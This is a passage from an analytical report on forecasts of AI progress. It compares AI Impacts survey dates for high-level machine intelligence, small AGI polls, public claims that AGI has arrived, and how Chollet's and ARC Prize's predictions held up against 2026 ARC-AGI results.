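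The form of the question also affects the answers. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked half of the participants for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The two forms should give the same forecast, but for machines doing every task better than people, answers to the first put even odds 17 years away and answers to the second put them 34 years away. The 2016 survey also used both forms, and the answers differed on all its forecasting questions. The estimate of 6.6 years for the Atari task is therefore much less precise than it looks.

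The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave every task in the table except the virtual-world one at least even odds of being achieved within ten years. Between 2022 and 2023, dates for the 32 older tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Dates moved about 1.2 years earlier for one-shot recognition, 1.6 for the Atari task and 2.4 for the random game, but these shifts could have been due to chance. The largest shift towards a later date was for the virtual-world task, which moved back about three and a half years, again possibly by chance. The researchers now expected it in 12 years, around 2035. Within three years of the survey, models were writing down the rules of games they had never seen, so the shift towards pessimism was badly timed even if 2035 turns out to be right.

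These later surveys can't show whether machines had already done a task. Grace, Stewart and colleagues kept every task from 2016, including any they thought machines had already managed. The curves they fitted to the answers begin on the day of the survey, so the combined date always lies in the future. A respondent who thought machines had already done the Atari task could give a very short wait but couldn't move the combined date into the past.

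### Dates for general AI

The best-known forecast from these surveys is about machines in general. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other participants estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

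| Answers given in | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

(The 2022 date for every task was originally reported as 2059, in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and became 2060 after small corrections.)

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes the latest survey answers, which became public only in September 2026. Participants gave them in the month o3-preview passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1, well before any model could play the ARC-AGI-3 games. The 1,580 participants whose answers counted had published at leading conferences and journals in 2023. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those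 places.

The forecast date for machines to do every task has moved earlier in each new survey. A good forecaster should not be able to predict which way her next revision will go. If anything, each year without such machines should push the date slightly later. Three revisions towards an earlier date therefore suggest that researchers had been underestimating progress. But this is weak evidence, because three revisions in the same direction can easily happen by chance and each survey had different participants. The date for every occupation moved 26 years later before it moved earlier. The gap between the two dates is strange, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues could not explain it.

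Neither definition explicitly requires a machine to learn from few examples. A machine trained on millions of hours of recorded bookkeeping would count if it did the books better and more cheaply than a person, even though a human trainee needs only months. High data costs might rule out some inefficient learners, but the definitions don't limit how much training a machine can use. "Every task" could arguably include learning a newly invented job from one demonstration, but AI Impacts did not tell participants whether to read the question that way, so the 2042 date can't serve as a forecast for few-shot learning.

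A smaller poll from October 2026 used a definition closer to this report's subject. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. This definition requires a system to handle new tasks but doesn't limit how many examples it may need.

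In that poll, 22.3% of the researchers said such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years, and 19.4% expected one in three to five years, for a total of 66%. But 52.4% of all participants said it required a fundamental discovery. These groups add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of participants expected general AI within five years, or thought it already existed, without believing that existing methods were enough. With only 103 participants, the poll is a weak guide to opinion among AI researchers as a whole.

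Of the definitions here, only ARC Prize's requires fast learning, because the system must acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. When ARC Prize reported Astra's results in September 2026, it said it was not claiming the model was AGI and gave no date for reaching AGI. So none of the forecasts with dates covers few-shot learning.

### Claims that it has arrived

In spring 2026, Semafor reported that the physicist who invented the term AGI and the head of Nvidia had both recently said that AGI was already here. The best models at the time scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people could learn and the models could not, so both men were wrong by ARC Prize's definition. They could have been right under a definition based on how much useful work a machine does.

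OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful when the company launched Astra on 3 September. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, says Brockman suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the beginning of the AGI era, then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard, who writes about education, points out that the suggestion is about how people will later see the launch, not about a test that Astra passed. It is also very hard to prove wrong, because Brockman did not say when people would look back or what would have to happen by then.

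Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI". He counts rapid learning among the areas where the public evidence shows a major advance, but thinks the model still falls short in real life, open-ended invention and most economically valuable work. Sutskever sees almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. He thinks models already know a great deal but still learn badly, and his ideal is a bright 15-year-old who can learn any job.

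### What Chollet said before and after

Chollet has long been one of the most prominent sceptics. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, published on 3 October 2026, Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated his remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry towards large language models. Chollet made the remark before o3, so it is not his verdict on Astra. Nobody can check it directly, because we can't see how research would have gone without OpenAI.

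Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* makes claims that are easier to test. In a passage he wrote in 2024 or later, he argues that a language model retrieves small programs it memorised in training and reapplies them. If a problem "has no direct equivalent in its training data," he says, the model is "helpless". He also argues that bigger models and more data will not fix this, because the weakness is inherent in fitting a smooth curve to examples. He writes that a network would need tens of thousands or even millions of attempts to learn how to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few.

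Results since then count strongly against a broad reading of this. Astra worked out the rules of hidden games and finished most levels in fewer moves than people, without any change to its weights. A model that needed a close match in its training data could have done this only if that data contained something very similar to each game. Astra could have practised on similar games, but ARC Prize had designed the hidden ones to have mostly different rules from the public set.

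A narrower reading is easier to defend. The book says that scaling alone will not let networks build new programs "on their own" while in use. By December 2024, Chollet was calling o3 a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, and guessed that it was searching through chains of reasoning. If reasoning models add that kind of search, they may have overcome the weakness without contradicting his argument against scaling. This defence would be more convincing if he had said in advance what would count as search, because almost any model that reasons before it answers could be described as searching.

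In its account of Astra, ARC Prize calls it a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, and meaningful progress towards generalisation. ARC Prize's co-founders, Chollet and Mike Knoop, both reviewed the account before publication, but it is not a statement of either's personal views. Together with Chollet's comments on o3, it suggests that he has changed his mind about whether systems built around language models can adapt to new tasks, but not about what AGI requires.

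### Predictions about ARC scores

Chollet's most precise prediction, made in December 2024, was that o3 would score less than 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even at its most expensive setting. The best commercial models scored below 5% the following May, which is consistent with his forecast, although those tests did not include the expensive early version of o3. The prediction was only about o3, so Claude Opus 5's score of 90.4% in July 2026 does not make it wrong. But anyone who used it in 2024 to argue that ARC-AGI-2 would stay difficult for AI for many years would have been wrong within 19 months.

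When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize expected at the time that the best ideas from harnesses would end up in the models themselves. This had already happened with chain-of-thought prompting, where users told models to reason step by step before developers built such reasoning in. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with the standard harness. This fits ARC Prize's forecast, but we can't tell from the score whether the improvement came from ideas in earlier harnesses or from better training in general.

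ARC Prize's failed prediction that models would need many more moves than people also matters for its definition of AGI. ARC Prize says counting moves measures how much experience of a game a player needed. By that measure, Astra has already met the "as efficiently as a human" part of the definition in this kind of game. The definition also requires the same efficiency with any skill that people can learn, which no set of small games can show.

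### Where the forecasts went wrong

The 2016 survey participants seem to have predicted dates that were too late for two of the six tasks, playing a random game and translating a new language, if the easier versions are a fair guide. They may have assumed a different method. The question about a random game suggests training on other games, but the model that did so well in September 2026 was a general one, pretrained on a huge amount of text. That assumption would help explain why they expected machines to manage the Atari task almost six years before the random game. The evidence for the random game is now better than for the Atari task, where the ban on game-specific knowledge makes that kind of pretraining a disadvantage.

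ARC Prize's error about moves concerned the meaning of its test more than the date. It set no year by which machines would play as efficiently as people, but it believed that models would still be less efficient even after they could finish the games. It wrongly assumed that exploring a game and understanding it would improve separately. But the organisers warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and that warning is more credible than one first given after Astra's result.

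A high score settles a forecast only to the extent that the test matches what the forecaster meant. The 2016 researchers were right not to treat BPL's success with handwritten characters as the end of one-shot recognition, because their question was about objects in real scenes. Someone who predicted in 2019 that no machine would soon solve ARC puzzles as accurately as people was clearly wrong. Someone who predicted that no machine would soon learn as efficiently as people has a stronger case, because the winning systems had been trained on far more material than anyone reads in a lifetime. But if the second person also put their prediction in terms of ARC at the time, they can't now switch to comparing total experience without admitting that ARC was a badly chosen test.

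A prediction about fast learning would be easier to score if it specified the task, the human comparison group and the prior experience allowed. One such prediction is "By the end of 2028, a model will need no more moves than the median first-time player on 90% of the levels in a set of hidden games whose format was unpublished when the model's training ended." Astra would meet every condition except the last, because the format of ARC-AGI-3 had been public since March and Astra's developers could have prepared for it. People who think Astra learned to learn should therefore give this prediction different odds from people who think it mainly had good practice, and results on the next unfamiliar format will show who was closer.
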